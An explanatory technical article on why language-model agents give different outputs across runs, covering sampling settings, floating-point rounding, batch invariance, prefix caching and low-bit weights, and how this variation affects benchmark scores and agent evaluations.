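# Inference nondeterminism and sampling settings in the evaluation of language-model agents

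## How an agent produces a run, and where chance enters

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model produces an action, such as a shell command or a database query. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which produces the next action. Developers and government institutes test agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete.

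Two runs of the same agent on the same task often differ. Some of this is deliberate, since many systems pick each fragment of text by a random draw weighted by the model's probabilities. But users who switch the draw off still see differences. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, notes that even with the draw off, commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs. It attributes this to batching (processing several users' requests together), unannounced model updates and changes to the provider's low-level routines. People call all of this "nondeterminism", but a random draw, a rounding difference and a web page that changed overnight need different remedies.

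### One request, from prompt to token

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each labelled with an integer. A vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary. The context is the text so far, converted to tokens. The model computes a vector *h*, a list of numbers that reflects the whole context, and uses it to give every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit: *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a learned vector and *b* a learned constant for that token. This arithmetic is not random in itself, so the same weights, input and numerical conditions give the same logits.

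A function called softmax then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, a number set by the user or the provider. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 49.0, 44.4 and 6.6 percent. At 0.5 they are 54.4, 44.6 and 1.0 percent, and at 2 they are 43.1, 41.0 and 15.9 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 nearly eliminates the third token but does little to separate the first two, because their logits are so close.

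The decoder is the part of the software that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, so it involves no random draw. Users usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software instead treats zero as an instruction to use greedy decoding. In vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, a temperature of zero also switches off the top-p and top-k limits described below. vLLM raises any temperature between zero and 0.01 to 0.01 and still samples. At that temperature, sampling is practically the same as greedy decoding if the top two logits are 0.1 apart, but if they are 0.01 apart, the runner-up would still be picked about 27 percent of the time.

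Two other common settings cut the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), in its survey of decoding methods, explains the argument for top-p, which is that a fixed *k* admits poor candidates when a few tokens are much more probable than the rest and excludes reasonable ones when many are about equally good. Temperature and top-p also interact. In the three-token example, with top-p at 0.5, two candidates remain at temperature 1 because the most probable token has only 49.0 percent. At temperature 0.5 that token has 54.4 percent and is the only one left, so the decoder always picks it, even though it was not set to greedy decoding.

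The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state. A number called the seed sets this state. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the usual method. The generator returns a number between 0 and 1, the decoder lays the token probabilities end to end along that interval, and it picks the token whose segment contains the number. In the example at temperature 1, the first token's segment runs from 0 to 0.490 and the second's from 0.490 to 0.934, so a draw of 0.47 picks the first token.

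A sampled run produces the same text again if it uses the same seed, the same probabilities, and the same number of draws in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script to show this. It loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small older model, and samples from each on a CPU with the same seed. The two outputs should match token for token.

The condition that the probabilities be the same matters most here. If the second logit rises by 0.15, from 1.9 to 2.05, greedy decoding switches from the first token to the second, even though the probabilities barely move, to 45.7, 48.1 and 6.2 percent. A shift toward the second-best token reverses the greedy choice whenever it is larger than the gap between the top two, so a small shift is enough when they are nearly tied. A sampled run can also change, even with a fixed seed. The first token's segment now ends at 0.457, so the same draw of 0.47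 picks the second token. In this example, a little under 4 percent of all possible draws give a different token after the shift. Rounding inside the processor can move logits between otherwise identical requests, usually by much less than 0.15, but a long output offers many near ties.

### The agent loop

After choosing each token, the decoder appends it to the context and the model computes logits again, until the output is complete. An agent wraps a second loop around this one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this second loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The agent software assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The agent executes any tool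 call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message.

Hydari and Iqbal write the loop as a chain of states. At round *r* the state *S* holds the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model produces an output *Y*, a parser turns *Y* into an action *A*, the environment returns an observation *O*, and all of these go into the next state:

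$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

Their running example is a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. The agent may generate a call that looks up the order in one run and a call that escalates the case to a human in another. The two calls differ by a few tokens, but the agent then receives different information in each run, and nothing in the loop makes the runs converge again.

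The trajectory of a run, also called a transcript or trace, is its full record, including model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's engineering guidance on evaluations distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The distinction matters for claims about variation because two quite different trajectories can reach the same outcome.

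### Where the variation comes from

Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation into six layers by where it enters. For most purposes, three sources are enough: the random draw, the numerical computation, and the environment with its tools. The table groups the six layers under these three sources.

| Layer in Hydari and Iqbal | What can differ between runs | Source | What holds it still |
|---|---|---|---|
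| Decoding | The token that the draw selects | Random draw | Same generator state and same probabilities |
| Model computation and serving | Logits, through batching, numerical precision, routing inside the model, or model version | Numerical computation | Control of hardware, software and batching; a seed usually cannot help |
| State and context construction | Retrieved documents, memory, tool list, assembled prompt | Environment and tools | Replay of the exact context |
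| Parsing and orchestration | Retries, timeouts, validation, fallback paths | Environment and tools | Fixed software versions, rules and timing |
| Tool and environment response | Database rows, web pages, clock time, user replies | Environment and tools | Snapshots or recorded tool outputs |
| Workflow or business consequence | The refund, report or code patch that results | None of its own; earlier differences accumulate here | Nothing directly; testers can only measure it over whole runs |

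The fit is imperfect because Hydari and Iqbal put model version in the same layer as rounding effects. A provider that replaces the weights behind an unchanged name has introduced a different system, and controlling rounding effects would not make the old and new systems agree. The context-construction layer is also easy to overlook, because the user's visible request stays the same. Bolin reports an early bug in Codex that caused it to list certain tools in an inconsistent order. He was concerned about speed, since a changed prompt prevents the server from reusing stored computation, but the bug also meant that requests that looked the same to the user could reach the model as different prompts.

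A developer may be unable to tell from a single failed test whether the cause was a real defect, an unlucky sample, a condition in the environment or some mixture. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this problem to flaky tests in conventional software, which pass and fail with no change to the code.

Testers can narrow down the source of variation by holding other sources fixed. Greedy decoding removes the random draw of tokens, and recorded tool outputs remove most of the variation from the environment. If the runs still diverge, and the logs confirm that the prompts and the model version matched, the numerical computation is the likely cause. Testers who rent a model through a provider can seldom control or check all of this. *Belief-State Engine* shows that they can instead run the methods under comparison on the same day with paired seeds, request a fixed model version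 where the provider offers one, repeat each episode with three sampling seeds, and replicate the work on a model with public weights.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

"We ran the model deterministically" often means only that the temperature was zero. That setting affects the decoder and doesn't guarantee that the logits repeat from run to run. Engineers also use "deterministic" for at least three different properties related to whether the logits repeat.

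The weakest is run-to-run determinism, which means that repeating the same computation on the same machine gives a bit-for-bit identical result. Graphics processors (GPUs) meet this standard more often than their reputation suggests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a test in which a GPU multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times and produces the same result every time. It argues that all the operations from prompt to logits, taken together, are normally deterministic in this sense, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same outputs.

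No individual user can arrange that, because the set includes everyone else's requests. Servers group requests into batches for efficiency, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Batch invariance means that a request gets bit-identical results whatever other requests the server processes with it. According to *CoRun* (2026), a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication) is batch-invariant if its result for a token does not depend on the batch size or the token's position in the batch. Most servers are not batch-invariant by default. An operator who counts all users' requests as part of the input can therefore truthfully call a server deterministic, even though each user sees answers to the same request vary.

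*BlockLock* (2026) compared requests processed alone with the same requests processed in ordinary batches, where the other requests changed between runs. On each type of hardware in the study, a request processed alone produced identical output tokens across repeated runs, and identical raw values for the twenty highest logits at every step. In the batches, agreement depended on the dataset, and some conditions still agreed fully. Batching can therefore cause differences but does not always do so, and a few matching runs are weak evidence that a server is batch-invariant.

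Agreement across hardware is the most demanding of the three. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a standard summation routine gives repeatable sums on the same GPU by default, but may return a different sum on another type of GPU because the library divides the numbers into blocks of a different size. NVIDIA now offers a stricter mode that gives identical sums on every GPU, but so far only for operations of this kind, and a language model also uses others. Batch invariance does not guarantee agreement across hardware. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page tells users to enable batch invariance for repeatable results from a live server, but limits the guarantee to the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

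### What a test score averages over

Testers usually summarize an agent's results with pass@1, the probability that the agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. If task *i* has success probability *qᵢ*, pass@1 is the mean of the *qᵢ* over all *N* tasks. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's own practice in similar terms, as the fraction of attempts that succeed across a set of tasks. Testers cannot observe *qᵢ* directly. Running each task once gives only a pass or a fail for each, so the share of passes is an estimate of pass@1.

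*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and found that single-run pass@1 estimates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. According to the paper, most papers report a single run per task.

Even an exact pass@1 doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50 percent, and so does an agent that has an even chance on every task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* therefore recommends two additional measures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. With three independent attempts, the first agent scores 50 percent on both, while the second scores 87.5 percent on pass@3 and 12.5 percent on pass^3. The second agent looks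 better to someone who wants to know whether a coding agent can ever find a fix, but much worse to someone who will let an agent issue refunds unattended.

All of these numbers describe a running system, of which the weights are one component. The score also depends on the decoding settings, the agent software, the tools and the inference stack (the hardware, numerical format, kernels, serving software, caches and decoder that turn fixed weights into output). The people who rely on the score usually use a different system. They may reach the model through another endpoint (an address at which a provider serves it), on other hardware, under heavier load, or with settings the testers never tried.

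Whether a difference between test runs and deployed runs undermines the test depends on what has changed. A deployed agent may never reproduce a test trajectory token for token, yet still solve the same share of tasks and make the same kinds of mistake equally often. It could also be perfectly repeatable but consistently worse than the tested agent, for example if its provider stores the weights at lower precision or caps its output length. The second case is a distribution shift, a change in how often each behaviour occurs, and comparing one run with another is a poor way to detect it.

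## Rounding, batch size and the scores of the next token

A logit is a long sum of numbers that come from other long sums earlier in the model. Processors store every intermediate result in a fixed number of bits, so they round at almost every step. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors depend on the order in which they add the numbers, and on a shared server that order can change from one request to the next.

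### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractions in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation. Some bits, the mantissa, hold the significant digits, and others, the exponent, record how large the number is. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16, which halves the memory. BF16 has fewer mantissa bits than FP16 because it covers a wider range of sizes. In every format, the gap between one storable value and the next grows with the size of the number.

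| Format | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. Let *a* = 0.0027, *b* = 0.0016 and *c* = 1 in BF16, which can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Computing (*a* + *b*) + *c* gives 0.0043 and then 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. Computing *a* + (*b* + *c*) gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and then 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. The small numbers affect the result only if they are added together first. In FP32 both orders give the same answer here, but for some other triples the last bits differ.

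Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the way numbers are grouped can change their total. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by adding four values of very different sizes and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the additions produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

### Thread timing and batch size

The usual explanation for why the order of additions changes between two identical requests was timing. A GPU has many cores working at once. Suppose 100 of them each hold one number and must add it to the same running total. An operation called an atomic add guarantees that every number is counted, but the cores add their numbers in whatever order they finish. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had believed that such unpredictable ordering caused the nondeterminism. Thinking Machines Lab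 quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the same belief.

Thinking Machines Lab accepts the part about rounding but not the part about timing. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times and found no differences, which should have appeared if timing were the cause. The results matched because the computation from prompt to logits normally contains no atomic adds. A batch usually contains enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole sum by itself. When several cores must share a sum, libraries have them add up fixed portions and then combine the portions in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on writing batch-invariant kernels, also says that unordered atomic operations are uncommon in this computation.

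The order of the additions does change with batch size, the amount of work processed together. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied the same row by the same matrix as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first one's result. On the GPU, the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, though each calculation gave the same answer every time the script ran. The test used large positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel, so the gap is far wider than a real model would produce, but the mechanism is the same. The library uses a different kernel, or divides up the sums differently, when the batch size changes.

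Batch size in turn depends on the load on the server. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this source of variation affects endpoints that run on CPUs or TPUs (Google's AI chips) as well as those that run on GPUs.

### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

Many operations in a model process each number separately, and batch size generally doesn't affect them. Three kinds of operation add numbers together, and in each, dividing the work to keep every core busy can change how the numbers are grouped.

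Normalisation rescales the vector that represents each token. In the common version, RMSNorm, the processor squares the vector's entries, averages the squares, takes the square root and divides each entry by the result. When the batch has plenty of tokens, each core processes whole vectors and adds the squares within each one in a fixed order. Making the batch larger gives each core more vectors to process but doesn't change that order. When there are fewer vectors than cores, some cores would sit idle, so a kernel written for speed splits each vector's sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which can change the rounded result.

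Much of the model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a sum of products. The software cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a modern GPU. For small outputs, libraries therefore split each sum across several cores (split-K), which changes how the additions are grouped. Batch size also affects which instructions the GPU runs. Its tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and instructions for different block sizes may add in different internal orders. A large block wastes most of its work on a small batch, so libraries switch to smaller blocks, and the fastest kernels for a batch of one usually don't use tensor cores.

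Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, observed this switching through its effect on a model's outputs. They varied how many tokens of a sequence Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, processed in one pass, and compared all the logits at 2,459 positions. Passes of two and three tokens gave bit-identical logits, and so did passes of four, five and six. The logits from a one-token pass never matched those from any wider pass, at any position. Rounding therefore changes abruptly where the software switches kernels, and two requests can run under different loads and still produce identical logits.

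A model uses earlier text through attention, which computes a weighted sum for each new token over stored vectors for all the tokens before it. During generation, each request contributes only one new token at a time, so there are few separate sums to distribute among the cores, but each may cover many thousands of earlier tokens. This makes it hard to avoid splitting a sum across cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens and a four-way split, each core adds up 250 entries, and a different number of splits groups the same entries differently. The fastest number of splits depends on how many cores the other requests leave free. *God Does Not Play Dice* traces this in kernel code where the batch size determines the number of splits, and therefore which part of the stored text each split covers. How the server divides and caches a long prompt can have a similar effect.

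Large models add a further sum because operators spread them over several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a result, and a communication routine adds the parts. *CoRun* points out that Ring AllReduce, a widely used routine, can add the parts in a different order depending on where a number sits in the block of data. So a request may get a different result if it occupies another slot in a batch of the same size. *CoRun* calls the absence of this effect position invariance. It is weaker than batch invariance because it only requires the result to stay the same when the slot changes but the overall shape of the computation does not.

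### The thousand-completion test

To see how much variation this produces in text, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two completions picked at random would therefore match less than 8 percent of the time.

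All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, where the text turned to his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 distinct texts must therefore have diverged later, among the 992. A few forks could produce that many, since seven independent two-way forks allow 128 different texts.

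When the testers switched on batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is good evidence that batch dependence caused the differences. The test covers one prompt on one model, so the figure of 80 may not be typical. It also provides no evidence about quality, since both birthplaces are correct. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels remain largely confined to debugging and verification.

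### Near ties

Rounding moves every logit at once, so whether the greedy choice flips depends on the difference between two errors. Write *z* for a logit and *δ* for the change that rounding makes to it. If token *a* leads, a rival token *j* overtakes it when

$$\delta_j - \delta_a > z_a - z_j$$

An error that raises both logits equally therefore has no effect.

Yuan and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities in two greedy runs that had been identical up to that token. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64. The first run's lead of almost six percentage points is a logit difference of only ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, which is one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them was enough to produce the second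 run's near-tie.

Khan and Kumar R tested how often this happens with Qwen3-0.6B in BF16, generating up to 128 tokens per prompt. Repeating the same computation changed none of 60 outputs. Running the prompts in batches of four changed 104 of 150 outputs. Batch size may not account for all of these changes, because the prompts in a batch also had to be padded to equal length, and padding without batching changed 102 of 150. Khan and Kumar R use the unbatched output as a baseline for comparison, without treating it as the correct one.

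They then pooled 296 diverging outputs and measured the gap between the top two logits at the first position where each differed. Some of these outputs came from a third condition, speculative decoding, in which the server checks several guessed tokens in one pass. The gap was never more than 0.375, and in 39 percent of cases it was exactly zero. Over all positions, the median gap was 3.12 and 1.5 percent were exact ties. Prompts with more near ties also diverged more often. With speculative decoding, 41 percent of outputs differed on a set of arithmetic problems, where 5.6 percent of positions had a gap of 0.25 or less. On two sets of science questions, where about 10 to 11 percent of positions had a gap that small, 81 and 74 percent of outputs differed.

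The same pattern appears when only the number format changes. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 arithmetic problems in BF16 and again in FP16. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, 30 of them at an exact BF16 tie. The rounding error that had built up through the model's 22 layers was no larger at the steps where the token flipped than at the steps where it didn't. This suggests that a tester can use the gaps between the top scores to predict where runs may diverge, without measuring the rounding error.

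The longer an output is, the more likely it is that a near tie will flip somewhere in it. Suppose, for illustration, that each token independently had a 0.5 percent chance of flipping. Then 47 percent of outputs would have changed within 128 tokens and more than 99 percent within 1,000. Real flips aren't independent, but measured divergence also rose with length. In Khan and Kumar R's speculative condition, 32 percent of outputs had diverged after 64 tokens and 60 percent after 128. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, can produce tens of thousands of tokens.

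### Accuracy across twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects benchmark scores in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, later presented at NeurIPS. They used greedy decoding on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, and five benchmarks: AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They ran each model on each benchmark in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran every configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

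The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for the two mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
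| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The contrast between BF16 and FP32 is the most secure result. The weights, prompts and set of configurations stayed the same, so rounding must be the source of nearly all the spread. Even in FP32, 24 percent of the first model's outputs and 30 percent of the second's on LiveCodeBench's hard problems differed somewhere across the 12 configurations. For the first model on MATH500, the paper gives the FP32 figure as 2.2 percent in the text and 5.8 percent in an appendix.

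FP16 is a less clear improvement. It has eight times finer steps than BF16 and delayed divergence. On AIME'24, the first model's outputs diverged after about 430 tokens on average, compared with 46 in BF16. But every AIME'24 problem still produced diverging outputs in FP16 for both reasoning models, and the second model's scores varied more than in BF16. How early two long chains of reasoning diverge seems to make little difference to the score, so greater precision makes scores more stable mainly when it prevents most outputs from diverging at all.

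Output length varied even more. The standard deviation of the first model's output length across the configurations, averaged over the AIME'24 problems, was about 9,190 tokens in BF16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Outputs were capped at 32,768 tokens, and 9,190 is more than half the largest standard deviation possible under that cap. So on many problems, some configurations probably reached the cap while others finished early. For the two non-reasoning models, which had a cap of 2,048 tokens, the BF16 averages were 211 and 119.

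### How much of the spread is chance

The paper's abstract leads with a variation of up to 9 percent in accuracy, which comes from the first model's AIME'24 result. With only 30 problems, a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. If a model solves each of *N* problems independently with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With *p* at 50 percent and *N* at 30, this comes to 9.1 points. Twelve runs in which a coin toss determined whether each answer was correct should show almost the same spread as the 12 configurations did.

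So the 9 points show that a greedy BF16 score from a reasoning model behaves like a random draw, not that the model is better on one GPU or at one batch size than another. The number is large in large part because the test is short. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's spread was 1.04 points. Independent draws at its accuracy of about 87 percent would give a spread of at most 1.5 points.

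Coin tosses overstate how much a score should vary, because real problems differ in difficulty. If a model always solved ten of the 30, never solved another ten and had an even chance on each of the rest, its score would have a standard deviation of only 5.3 points. Yuan and colleagues also ran AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7, averaged 16 or 64 runs in each of six A100 configurations, and reported how much those averages varied. If the runs were independent, multiplying that variation by the square root of the number of runs gives a rough estimate of the spread of a single run's score. The six estimates, two for each number format, range from 3 to 7 points and centre on about 5. Greedy decoding in BF16 on the same six configurations had a spread of 5.4 points, with between 11 and 16 problems solved. On this evidence, setting the temperature to zero made a single score hardly more stable than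 sampling would have.

The BF16 spread on the L40S was 11.8 points, wider than expected from coin tosses, although six sets of coin tosses would still show a spread that wide about one time in seven. Larger rounding errors don't explain the extra spread, since the model's token probabilities varied slightly less on the L40S than on the A100. It may be luck, or the configurations may really differ, but six runs are too few to establish that.

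The averages are better evidence of whether hardware and batch size shift a model's accuracy, because averaging removes most of the chance variation. Averaged over 64 sampled BF16 runs, the first model's AIME'24 accuracy was between 54.2 and 55.2 percent in the six A100 configurations. Single runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so chance alone would give these averages a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. The actual figure was 0.4, so any effect of GPU count or batch size on the underlying accuracy was too small to detect. In the terms used earlier, rounding caused large-scale path divergence but no visible distribution shift.

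Two evaluations can report similar totals while disagreeing on many individual items, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Du and colleagues warn of this, and found that switching Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16 changed whether its final answer was right on 19 percent of arithmetic problems. The share of items affected depends on the task. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, only 26 percent of the same model's outputs matched token for token, but 98 percent agreed on whether the code passed its tests.

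FP32 removes the spread between greedy runs but does not make the score a better estimate. The first model solved 13 of the 30 AIME'24 problems (43.3 percent) in every FP32 configuration, while its sampled runs averaged about 54 percent. Part of that difference may come from greedy decoding itself, but the FP32 score is still a single result on 30 problems, even though it repeats exactly.

The spread between single runs matters to anyone comparing models. If each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 7, so a 7-point lead on AIME may be due to chance. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) raises this problem with AIME 2025, which also has 30 questions and on which most published comparisons used a single run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran its AIME tests with ten random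 seeds per model and used three for larger benchmarks such as MATH500.

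## Caches, low-precision weights and other serving choices

Even without batching, a server can give two different answers to the same prompt. Operators make models faster and cheaper to run by reusing earlier results, storing weights in fewer bits, running only part of the model for each token and guessing several tokens ahead. Some of these choices only affect rounding, but others change what the model computes, so extra precision would not restore the original answers.

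### Prefix caching

In each layer, attention uses a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets, and the value is the content that is weighted and summed. In the usual design, both depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same text, the keys and values for that text should therefore be identical, so a server can save them from one request and reuse them in the next. This is called prefix caching, and most serving programs turn it on by default.

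Agents depend heavily on prefix caching. An agent resends its whole transcript at each step, so after the first step nearly all of the prompt is already in the cache. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) timed an agent's requests on a single GPU. They took 0.29 seconds on average with prefix caching and 0.87 seconds without it.

The stored keys and values differ slightly from those a fresh computation would give. The server computed the keys and values for the agent's earlier replies one token at a time, as it generated them. If it recomputes the transcript from the start, it processes the same tokens in large blocks, which can involve different kernels and a different order of addition. Caching also affects the newest part of the prompt, because when the rest is cached, the server processes only that part, in a smaller pass.

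Khan and Kumar R measured these two effects separately in an experiment on speculative decoding, where the arithmetic is similar. They took 5,253 positions in text that Qwen3-0.6B had generated one token at a time and checked whether changing the computation changed the top token. Processing several tokens in one pass changed it at 40 positions. Processing one token at a time, but with cached keys and values from multi-token passes, changed it at 42. So rounding differences already in the cache matter about as much as those from the current pass, and they stay in the cache, where they can affect later tokens. Neither method was clearly more accurate. Ordinary one-token decoding disagreed with a 32-bit copy of the model at 34 of 5,380 positions, and decoding from the altered cache disagreed at 25.

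### Eighty agent episodes with and without the cache

Patodiya tested how often such differences change what an agent does. The test used 80 multi-turn episodes, averaging about ten requests each, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated software through tool calls. Decoding was greedy, every request used the same seed, and the server handled one request at a time, which rules out random draws and batching with other requests. The ten configurations covered three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, two serving programs (vLLM and llama.cpp) and weight formats from 3 to 16 bits.

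With prefix caching off, repeating the 80 episodes changed nothing in any configuration, and all 277,280 tokens and their server-reported log-probabilities matched. With caching on, between 36 and 91 percent of episodes differed from the uncached version, depending on the configuration. In most configurations, the first difference typically came within the first few requests, so the rest of the episode built on it.

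A cache's contents depend on what the server has already processed, so Patodiya ran Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp with the episodes in ten random orders, starting a fresh server for each. The table shows how often the cached and recomputed paths diverged. It also shows, for one fixed order, how common near ties were and how much the cache typically changed the gap between the top two logits.

| Weight format | Episodes that diverged | Tokens with a top-two gap below 0.1 | Median change in the gap |
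|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.6% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.6% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.14 |

Changing the order of the episodes moved these divergence rates by only a few points, but 12 to 20 of the 80 episodes, depending on the format, diverged in some orders and not in others. The small drop from 4-bit to 3-bit may be specific to this set of episodes.

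Low-bit weights could raise divergence by making near ties more common or by enlarging the difference between the two paths. The second explanation fits the table better, because near ties were about equally common in every format, while the gap changed roughly four to six times as much with low-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

The extra divergence could come from the rounded weights or from the kernels that compute with them. To test this, Patodiya expanded the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file, so that the 16-bit kernels computed with the same rounded values. On the four orders tested, 33.4 percent of episodes diverged, compared with 81.9 percent for the ordinary 4-bit model and 37.5 percent for the original 16-bit one. At four bits, the extra divergence therefore comes mainly from llama.cpp's arithmetic. For low-bit weights, llama.cpp rounds the numbers coming into each multiplication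 to 8 bits, and it uses one kernel for passes of up to eight tokens and another for longer ones. Patodiya did not separate these two possible causes. The vLLM runs used only 16-bit weights, so the increase may not occur on other engines.

### What earlier requests leave behind

When Patodiya ran the episodes twice with prefix caching on, between 9 and 78 percent of them changed from one run to the other, depending on the configuration.

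On llama.cpp, the main cause was a second, server-level cache. Since October 2025 the program has by default kept whole conversations in main memory and searched them for the one that best matches the start of a new request. Rerunning the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B changed 31 of 80 episodes with the default setting, but only 1 with this cache disabled and ordinary prefix caching left on. A full uncached run between the two cached ones raised the number to 62, but only if the server-level cache was active. On another machine, five random orders changed 20 to 29 percent of episodes, so the size of the effect depends on what the server has already processed. Disabling the server-level cache made requests about 5 percent slower.

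vLLM has no such second layer, but its prefix cache lasts as long as the server process. When each run started on a fresh server, none of the 80 episodes changed. When two runs shared a process, 7 changed in one session and 22 in another with the same model, and Patodiya did not establish why the two sessions differed.

None of this variation appears to be random. In another control, Patodiya served 100 arithmetic problems in each of the four formats, twice with recomputation and twice from a cache in a known state. The two runs of each method matched exactly on every problem, in all three sessions per format. But the two methods differed on 2 problems at 16 bits, 43 at 8 bits, 43 at 4 bits and 60 at 3 bits. The request and the contents of the cache fully determined the server's output, but users control only the request. A tester who replays a failed run from a perfect record of the prompts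 may therefore not see the failure again.

### Whether the cache affects accuracy

The agent episodes are a poor measure of success rates, because the models solved between 1 and 19 percent of them. Patodiya measured outcomes on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems of which these models solve about nine in ten. Across 1,300 paired answers in five configurations, 13 were right only with the cache and 7 only without it. Accuracy was thus 0.46 percentage points higher with the cache (95 percent interval −0.15 to +1.15), so any average loss on these problems is likely to be very small. The result may not hold for agents, because one changed tool call can alter everything that follows.

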